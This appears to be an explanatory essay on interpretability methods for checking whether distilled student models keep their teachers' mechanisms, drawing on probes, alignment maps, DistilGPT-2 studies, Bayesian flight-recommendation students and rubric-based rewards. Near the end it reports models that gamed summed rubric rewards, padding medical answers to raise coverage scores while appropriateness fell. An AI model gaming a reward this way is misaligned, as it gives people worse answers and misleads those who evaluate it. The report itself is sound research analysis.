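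In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. Probes test the first condition, and removal and injection test the second.

The third suggests a check that needs no editing. Suppose the probe wrongly detects a link in an email from an unknown sender that doesn't mention money. If the student relies on this mistaken state, its answer should be near 0.571 instead of 0.077. Many such errors would be good evidence that the student uses the state, though a confusing phrase could also distort the probed state and the answer separately.

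### Matching single neurons to features

Kodialam and colleagues looked for the clinical teacher's features by matching each unit in the student to the feature it correlated with most. A unit can correlate strongly with a feature even if it represents something else. In the invented mailbox, a unit that records only whether an email is spam would correlate at 0.51 with links, 0.50 with mentions of money and 0.49 with unknown senders. The clinical unit matched to hearing loss had a correlation of 0.487. The late-layer units that Kodialam and colleagues examined are especially likely to track the answer.

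Random matches would also do well on Kodialam and colleagues' count of different matched features. If the layer had 300 units, pairing each one at random with one of the 106 features for death would cover about 100 features, whereas the student covered only 71. For surgery, random pairing would cover about 279 of the 2,000 features, compared with 86 for the student. A higher count alone is therefore not evidence of better matching. The increase from 41 to 71 after imitation could mean the units had become more specific, or only more varied.

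A fairer test would choose the matches using half the patients, measure the correlations on the other half, and repeat the whole search with the features shuffled between patients. That would account for chance matches, but it wouldn't test whether the student uses the matched features. Haskins and Adams found a component in BERT and one in its distilled student that matched closely, with a similarity of 0.93 (1 is identical). Disabling the matched component in each model reduced BERT's performance by 77% and the student's by only 5%.

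Neuron matching can also miss attributes because networks often spread one variable over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to compare pairs of objects. Researchers couldn't match any group of its neurons to the steps of the expected algorithm, but they found the steps after rotating a layer's coordinates.

### If the map can be anything

A rotation is a simple case of an alignment map, an invertible function φ that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. The experimenter reserves some of these coordinates for each of the teacher's variables. To swap the money variable between two emails, the experimenter applies φ to both emails' activations, exchanges the coordinates reserved for money, and converts the results back. Training adjusts only φ, so that the student gives the teacher's answer after as many swaps as possible.

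The risk is that φ creates variables the student doesn't have. Geiger and colleagues give the example of computing whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. Another circuit checks only the first pair and computes the final answer in one step from all four objects. It has no variable for whether the second pair matches, but a change of coordinates can construct one, because the second pair matches exactly when the first check and the final answer agree. Under a permissive enough definition, this circuit also implements the obvious algorithm.

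Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. If φ can be any invertible function, some choice of φ perfectly matches a network to any algorithm for its task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs, as with finite texts.
- Every input produces a different state in each layer.
- Each layer has states that lead to every possible answer.
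- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

Because every input has its own state, the map φ can identify the input from its state and compute whatever variables the algorithm needs. After a swap, the inverse of φ can output any state that leads the network to the predicted answer. φ then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to turn the state into an answer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network each variable is.

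Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a model reads a sentence about two people and names the one who receives something. When the map was flexible and non-linear, language models with random weights reached perfect interchange accuracy even though they couldn't do the task. On the pairs task, an untrained network's interchange accuracy exceeded 80%.

Some maps exist but are hard to learn. For an algorithm that copies the first object before doing anything else, accuracy on new swaps stayed near 50%. When the researchers trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% accuracy on them, which suggests it had memorised them.

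### Restricting the map and testing it on new inputs

The experiment most relevant to distillation used two algorithms that always give the same answer. One computes "(A and B) or (B and C)", and the other computes "B and (A or C)", where each letter stands for whether two objects match. Sutter and colleagues used interchange training to put one of these algorithms into a network, then tested the network for both.

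With no map or a linear map, the trained layer perfectly matched the algorithm the network had learned. The match with the other algorithm was only about 75% in a network trained on the first algorithm, and about 65% in one trained on the second. With a non-linear map, both algorithms matched almost perfectly. So, at least in a small network, a restricted map can distinguish a student that follows its teacher's steps from one that reaches the same answers by other steps, but an unrestricted map can't.

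A student trained with interchange interventions needs no such map. For a student trained only on answers, a linear map is a reasonable first choice, but it assumes that the student stores its attributes linearly, and researchers have found small networks that don't. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that uses a variable stored non-linearly. Even so, if a linear map fails to find an attribute, that doesn't prove the attribute is missing.

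Testing the map on new kinds of input also helps. In the sentence task, the first test used new sentences but not necessarily new names. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the random network. On the trained network, the non-linear map still worked perfectly and the linear one did fairly well. For the spam student, the experimenter could fit the map to emails that mention dollars and prizes, then test it on emails about refunds and unpaid invoices.

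Geiger and colleagues accept both the theorem and the claim that a network implements every algorithm it can be mapped to in this way, but they deny that every such mapping is a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what the network will do in new situations. For example, if a child uses the obvious algorithm to compare shapes and faces, the child should also be able to compare arrows pointing up and down.

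This standard is sensible, but the map still needs to be restricted. In the experiment with A, B and C, the non-linear maps matched the wrong algorithm even on freshly generated inputs. So an experimenter should report the results for a rival algorithm and an untrained student alongside those for the teacher. If all three score 99%, the trained student's score is not evidence that it computes as its teacher does.

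### What DistilGPT-2 kept from GPT-2

Haskins and Adams combined several of these tests to compare GPT-2, which has 12 layers, with its six-layer student DistilGPT-2. The main task was to continue a sequence of numbers scattered among other words. To find the components that mattered, they replaced each one's activations with their average on scrambled sequences and kept those whose replacement reduced the model's preference for the right number by at least 20%.

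The student kept the main steps. Both models have attention heads that detect the numbers, move them to the end of the text and work out the next one. Probes and injections gave evidence for these roles. In the student, for example, a probe at the end of the text decoded the whole sequence 5% of the time in one layer and 60% in the next, which contains the head that moves the numbers. Restoring that head's normal output in a run on a scrambled sequence recovered over six times as much of the right answer as restoring the output of any other head in its layer.

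Other parts of the student differed from the teacher. One student block seems to combine the work of two consecutive teacher blocks that compute the next number. The student had no counterpart to a teacher head that detects repeated items, or to an unhelpful block that pushed the teacher towards repeating the last number.

The student also depended more on each component it kept. The table shows how much the preference for the right number changed when the researchers disabled one head.

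| Role of the head | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated items | −28% | No counterpart |
| Detects the numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moves them to the end | −42% | −73% |
| Works out the next number | −35% | −78% |

Disabling a single component reduced performance by an average of 3.1% in GPT-2 and 12.2% in DistilGPT-2. Students of BERT and Llama were also more fragile than their teachers, although the gap for Llama was only 1.4 points. The students' fewer layers may explain much of this, since a smaller network has less room for backup components. Haskins and Adams suspect that such students will also perform worse on unfamiliar inputs, but disabling components doesn't test that.

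They also propose a single score for how well two models' mechanisms align. It pairs each teacher component with the most similar one in the student, then averages

similarity × (1 − difference in importance),

where importance is the effect of disabling the component, scaled so that the most important one in each model scores 1. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 scored 0.95 on number sequences. But they also scored 0.94 when the numbers were written as words, a task on which the student preferred the wrong answer. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which were never teacher and student, scored 0.77. Components that matter little in both models can raise the average, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the student has kept the mechanism that produces the answer.

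GPT-2 is itself opaque, so researchers had to work out its mechanism before they could look for it in the student. The results bear on whether mechanisms survive distillation, but they are only indirect evidence about a teacher such as a spam filter or a Bayesian agent. The steps of such a teacher are known from the start, but the student is a very different kind of model from its teacher.

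## Comparing the student's own answer with the one composed from its attributes

When the teacher is a formula, an experimenter can apply it to the student's own attribute values for an email, which side heads or probes supply. The resulting probability is the compositional prediction. The probability that the student gives directly from the text is its end-to-end prediction, and the gap is the difference between the two. An experimenter can calculate the gap without editing the email or the student's internal states, and can do so for untagged emails.

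Suppose the student gives one email a 0.95 chance of containing a link, a 0.9 chance of coming from an unknown sender and a 0.1 chance of mentioning money. Its end-to-end answer is 0.83. The Naive Bayes filter accepts only yes or no for each attribute, so the comparison requires a rule for handling values like 0.95.

| Way of composing | Composed answer | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Round each reading to yes or no | 0.571 | 1.30 |
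| Weight each log-odds contribution by its reading | 0.526 | 1.48 |
| Average the filter's answers over all eight combinations | 0.536 | 1.44 |

The log-odds in the middle row are −5.53 + 0.95 × 2.77 + 0.9 × 3.04 + 0.1 × 2.60, or about 0.10. The last row assumes the three readings are independent.

These results are similar because the readings are fairly confident. When readings are unsure, the choice between rounding and weighting matters much more. For an email that is certainly from an unknown sender and certainly doesn't mention money, raising the link reading from 0.45 to 0.55 moves the rounded answer from 0.077 to 0.571, but the weighted one only from 0.225 to 0.277. The experimenter has to fix the method before seeing the results, since otherwise they could pick whichever made the gap smallest. Rounding removes much of the leaked information that a continuous reading can carry. If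 class weighting has added a constant to the student's log-odds, as in the clinical study, the experimenter should subtract it before comparing the answers.

### Finding the cause of a gap

A gap can arise because the attribute readings are poor, because the student uses other information in the email, or because it combines the attributes by a different rule. To separate these causes, the experimenter needs people to tag a sample of emails. Keeping only the emails whose three rounded readings all match the tags rules out wrong readings as the cause of a gap.

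The next step is to sort the remaining emails into eight groups, one for each combination of attributes. The teacher gives every email in a group the same answer, which is 0.571 for emails with a link, an unknown sender and no mention of money. If the student gives nearly all of those emails about 0.83, it probably combines the attributes differently. If its answers range from 0.2 to 0.95, it is using something besides the attributes. A clue that always accompanies one combination of attributes would look like a different rule for combining them, but editing the clue alone would reveal it.

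We can learn little from a single email about why the student's own answer differs from the composed one. Suppose the email in the example does mention money, but as "five grand", which the reading missed. With the correct tags, the teacher's answer is 0.947, or 2.89 in log-odds. The student's own answer, 1.59, is almost exactly halfway between that and 0.29, the answer composed from its rounded readings. The student might have partly recognised the mention of money, or its answer might have another cause.

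Researchers use a similar filter to study how language models answer questions with several parts. A model may correctly answer that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and that Warsaw lies on the Vistula, but fail to name the river that flows through her birthplace. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" for how often a model gets the full question wrong when it answers all the parts correctly. If a model answers both parts of 80 questions correctly but only 60 of the full questions, the gap is 25%. Missing facts can't explain those 20 failures, just as wrong readings can't explain a gap in the filtered emails. But a model may also get the full question right because the answer appeared in its training data, so a small gap doesn't prove that it combined the parts.

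### A large gap can be useful, and a zero gap can mislead

The gap measures how far the student departs from the teacher's formula, and the formula can be wrong. If the filter is calibrated, 57% of emails with a link, an unknown sender and no mention of money are spam. Suppose half of these emails also have a forged company logo, and 83% of that half are spam, compared with 31% of the rest. A student that detects the logo can answer 0.83 for emails that have it and 0.31 for those that don't. With a cut-off of 0.5, the student labels 76% of these emails correctly, while the filter labels them all spam and is right 57% of the time. The student is more accurate because it departs from the formula, and the composed answer would explain its decisions poorly.

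In this example, the student's probability is 0.26 higher than the filter's on half the emails and 0.26 lower on the rest, so the average gap is close to zero. The experimenter should therefore average the absolute gap.

A zero gap doesn't prove that the student uses its attributes, since accurate side heads and an accurate answer head will agree even if they work separately. The answer could also influence the attributes, as in the halo effect, where people's overall impression of something often influences how they rate its individual qualities. A student that decided on "spam" first and then filled in suspicious attributes to match would also show a small gap. As with probes, mistakes are better evidence. If the student misreads an attribute and its answer follows the misreading, it probably relies on that reading.

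### Beliefs and recommendations in the flight task

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared composed and end-to-end answers in the language models that Qiu and colleagues had trained to recommend flights. One student had learned from the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations and another from users' true choices. Both started from the same model. To count as a Bayesian decision maker, a student had to meet four requirements:

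- Its recommendations match the assistant's.
- Its internal states represent the assistant's beliefs about what the user prefers.
- Its recommendations depend on those beliefs.
- It turns the beliefs into a recommendation as the assistant does, by choosing the flight with the highest expected value.

The table shows the main results for Gemma 2 9B. "Agreement" means agreement with the assistant, which is itself sometimes wrong about the user.

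| Measure | Trained on the assistant's recommendations | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of the student's own answers | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Error in the decoded beliefs (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Correct response to its own injected beliefs | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Correct response to the other student's beliefs | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Agreement of answers composed from decoded beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |

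Both students agreed with the assistant far more often than the original model did, whose agreement rate was close to the 1/3 expected from guessing. As expected, changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference, because the order doesn't affect the assistant's beliefs. When the assistant's student was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. The true-choice student gave them 48% and 26%, so its mistakes were less sensible. Both students were much more confident than the assistant, giving their chosen flight a probability of 74% and 72% on average, compared with the assistant's 46%.

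Linear probes were trained on each model's activations to recover the assistant's probabilities for the user's preferences before the last round. A probe that treated all preferences as equally likely would have an error (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the flight feature. Probes on both students had a lower error than this from the middle layers onwards, while probes on the original model did not. But in any given conversation, the probe's accuracy didn't predict how closely the student's probabilities for the flights matched the assistant's, so it was unclear whether the student used the preference probabilities at all.

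To test whether the student uses these beliefs, the researchers changed them. For each flight feature, they took the 500 training conversations in which the assistant's belief in a preference, such as a liking for cheap flights, was strongest, and averaged the student's internal states. They then mixed this average in equal parts with the student's states during a new conversation. If the new belief would change the assistant's recommendation, the student should switch to the same flight. Otherwise it should keep its original choice. The score weights both kinds of case equally, so a student that never changes its choice gets 0.5.

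By this test, the assistant's student uses its beliefs and the true-choice student hardly does. The true-choice student scored 0.52, or 0.54 in the appendix's breakdown by feature. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on the assistant's student. However, the researchers chose the injection layers and positions to suit the assistant's student, so the true-choice student's low score may be partly due to editing in the wrong place.

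Even in the assistant's student, the belief is spread across layers and tokens. The edit had to cover eight layers and more than 30 tokens. In a tuning run, the student made 82% of the required changes when the edit covered 32 tokens, but only 24% when it covered four. In the upper layers, probes could still decode the belief, but injecting a new one no longer affected the recommendation.

Injecting beliefs from the assistant's student into the true-choice student raised the true-choice student's score from 0.52 to 0.61. The reverse exchange lowered the score of the assistant's student from 0.77 to 0.61. Better beliefs therefore help but explain only part of the gap, so the two students probably also differ in how they use them. Alternatively, the second round of training may have changed how each network encodes beliefs, in which case some of the loss comes from the mismatch between encodings.

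For the last requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues calculated the average preference for each feature from the decoded beliefs and used the assistant's formula to pick the flight. Agreement rose by only 0.02 for the assistant's student but by 0.09 for the true-choice student, which evidently had information it didn't fully use. They conclude that the assistant's student is as Bayesian as its beliefs allow.

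That conclusion depends on two things the figures can't establish. Linear probes recover only part of what a network represents, so a better probe might raise the composed score and widen the difference. Similar agreement rates also don't show that the two routes pick the same flights. If the composed answers are wrong 14% of the time and the student's own answers 16%, the two could differ on anything from 2% to 30% of conversations. The researchers also compared the probabilities that the two routes give to the flights, and found a divergence of 0.106 for the assistant's student and 0.354 for the other. This comparison is better evidence than the agreement rates that the assistant's student roughly follows the formula.

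The pattern was weaker in another model:

| Model | Student | Composed agreement | Gain over its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Assistant's recommendations | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | True choices | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Assistant's recommendations | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | True choices | 0.74 | 0.06 |

In Qwen, both students left a similar amount of information unused, and injecting beliefs into the assistant's student had almost no effect. Learning from a Bayesian teacher doesn't reliably produce a student that uses its beliefs the way the teacher does.

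The assistant that taught the Gemma student updates its beliefs after every choice. The student's own procedure seems closer to considering all the choices at once, which would give the same result. To test this, the researchers blocked part of the flow of information between rounds. Agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.56 when the student could only update step by step, and to 0.68 when it could only look back over all the rounds together. Because both restrictions lowered agreement, neither procedure fully describes the student.

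Tsvilodub and colleagues say that the assistant's student only partially meets the last two requirements. They tested from the outside how it turns beliefs into choices, without intervening on that step, and they studied only one highly structured task with a known Bayesian solution.

### Preference models built from named qualities

Other researchers build one model that answers directly and another that composes its answer from attributes, then compare how well the two work. Their results give some evidence of how much accuracy is lost by composing the answer, though they don't measure the gap within a single student.

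A preference model scores a language model's responses according to how much people would like them. Developers use such scores to train the language model or to select its best response. The standard kind is a neural network that reads the response and outputs one number. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, built a transparent alternative. They prompted a language model to score each response on 13 qualities, such as readability and factual accuracy, added the response's length, and fitted a logistic regression to people's choices between pairs:

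P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ_c λ_c [r_c(A) − r_c(B)]),

where r_c is the score for quality c, λ_c is its weight and σ converts log-odds into a probability. This is the same kind of formula as the spam filter's, applied to differences.

In the comparison, each preference model picked the best of 16 generated responses to each prompt. Another language model, Claude 2, then compared the pick with a random response from the same set. The table shows how often the pick won on a dataset of conversations with an assistant and on one of questions from online forums.

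| Preference model | Assistant conversations | Forum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, based on Flan-T5 | 0.588 | 0.564 |
| Composed, qualities scored by Flan-T5 | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Composed, qualities scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.810 | 0.672 |

The fairest comparison is between the two versions that use Flan-T5, a model with 3 billion parameters. The composed version was clearly better on conversations, but on forum questions the difference was smaller than the standard errors. GPT-3.5 is a stronger model, so its results are better evidence of how much good attribute readings help.

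The composed models were also harder to exploit. When a preference model picks the best response from a larger pool, it is more likely to pick one that it overrates. Go and colleagues measured this by treating the scores of a separate preference model, trained on more data, as the truth. The composed models' scores stayed closer to those reference scores, and two composed models trained on different halves of the data agreed with each other more than two standard models did. A composed model has only 14 weights to fit, which leaves little room to learn accidental patterns.

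However, the explanations are less clear than the formula suggests. One of the 13 attributes is "helpfulness", which had the largest weight in the GPT-3.5 version. Both datasets record which response people found more helpful, so this attribute is nearly the same as the overall judgement. In the Flan-T5 version, the largest weight was 0.420, on "fails to consider context". Taken literally, this would mean that ignoring context raises a response's score. But in the example GPT-3.5 scores that Go and colleagues print, good responses score higher on this attribute than bad ones, so the scale seems to run opposite to its name.

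*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) repeated the method with qualities that a language model found automatically. On forum questions, 50 such qualities predicted people's choices 67.9% of the time, against 65.9% for the 14 hand-written ones. On conversations, they reached 68.1%, slightly below the 68.9% for the hand-written ones. More accurate prediction didn't lead to better selection. On forum questions, the model with 50 qualities picked winning responses 55% of the time, while the model with 14 automatic qualities predicted choices less accurately (65.8%) but picked winning responses 68.5% of the time.

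Attributes can also supplement an end-to-end model instead of replacing it. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) predicted which of two comments would get more votes in 45 Reddit communities. A model without attributes was right 83.7% of the time. Adding scores for 19 attributes, such as humour and politeness, gave 84.0%, and adding the internal states of the networks that predict those attributes gave 84.9%. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) added named features to several older preference models and reports larger gains in pairwise accuracy, of about 7–11%. In these models the answer can still depend on the full text, so the attribute scores don't fully explain it.

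### Checklists against one overall judgement

A rubric is a checklist for one task. For a medical question, it might require the response to name the right dose and warn against correcting too quickly. A language model acting as judge can check each item separately, with a formula adding up the results, or it can read the whole rubric and give one overall score. These two methods resemble the composed and end-to-end answers, except that the judge giving an overall score has also seen the list of attributes.

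There are good arguments for checking each criterion separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this to avoid the halo effect. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that an overall verdict dilutes each criterion because the verdict also depends on differences in all the others. In *Thomson* (2026), a judge that checked separate criteria agreed more closely with four legal experts than one that gave only an overall score.

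Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared the two methods as rewards for training. Their explicit reward is

r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets item j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the item's weight. Their implicit reward is the judge's overall score after reading the rubric. The implicit reward produced the best models overall. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as brittle, though easier to interpret. The rubric itself seems to matter more than the way of combining its items: on 1,000 medical prompts, a model trained on overall scores with a rubric got 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for one trained on overall scores without it.

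One weakness of the sum is that easy items can make up for a missed crucial one. In Gunjal and colleagues' scheme, an essential item has a weight of 1 and an optional one 0.3, so four optional items outweigh a missed essential one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows what happens when training exploits this. The researchers trained a small language model on medical rubrics, varying only how the items were combined. They scored its answers for coverage, using detailed checklists like those used in training, and for appropriateness, using separate criteria written by physicians.

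| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Items checked separately and added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same items, in groups that count only if every item holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

When told only that a baby had a fever, the model trained on the sum wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Training for answers 42% shorter raised appropriateness by only about a point, so length wasn't the main cause of the loss. Training on the overall score recovered nearly 40% of the loss, but that model was still well below the original. The results were similar for dialogue, but in science, changing only the combining rule helped much less.

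The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) found the same trade-off on a set of hard medical questions. Adding up items gave a higher raw score than an overall judgement (56.2 against 50.5), but a much lower score after adjustment for length (3.8 against 31.9).

These findings seem to contradict those of Go and colleagues, whose composed scores were harder to exploit than a standard model's. The attributes may explain the difference. Go and colleagues included "too long" and "repetitive" in their list and fitted the weights to people's choices, whereas most rubric items reward a response for containing something and few penalise padding. Training a model on a score also exploits the score's flaws more than picking the best of a few hundred responses does.

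The formula matters less when the aim is only to judge existing responses. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the verdicts on individual items fixed and tried several ways of weighting them. The share of pairs in which the better response scored higher stayed between 71.3% and 73.3%. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that equally weighted items can still affect the total unequally, because an item has more influence when the judge's scores on it separate good from bad responses more sharply. It also notes that when the judge is very confident, using its probabilities is almost the same as rounding them.

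The individual readings were a bigger problem. Qian and colleagues edited correct responses so that each violated exactly one item, then asked two language models to check every item separately. One model flagged the violated item and no others in only 27% of cases, and the other did so in 34%. When the readings are this unreliable, an answer composed from them can differ from a good end-to-end answer even if the formula is right.
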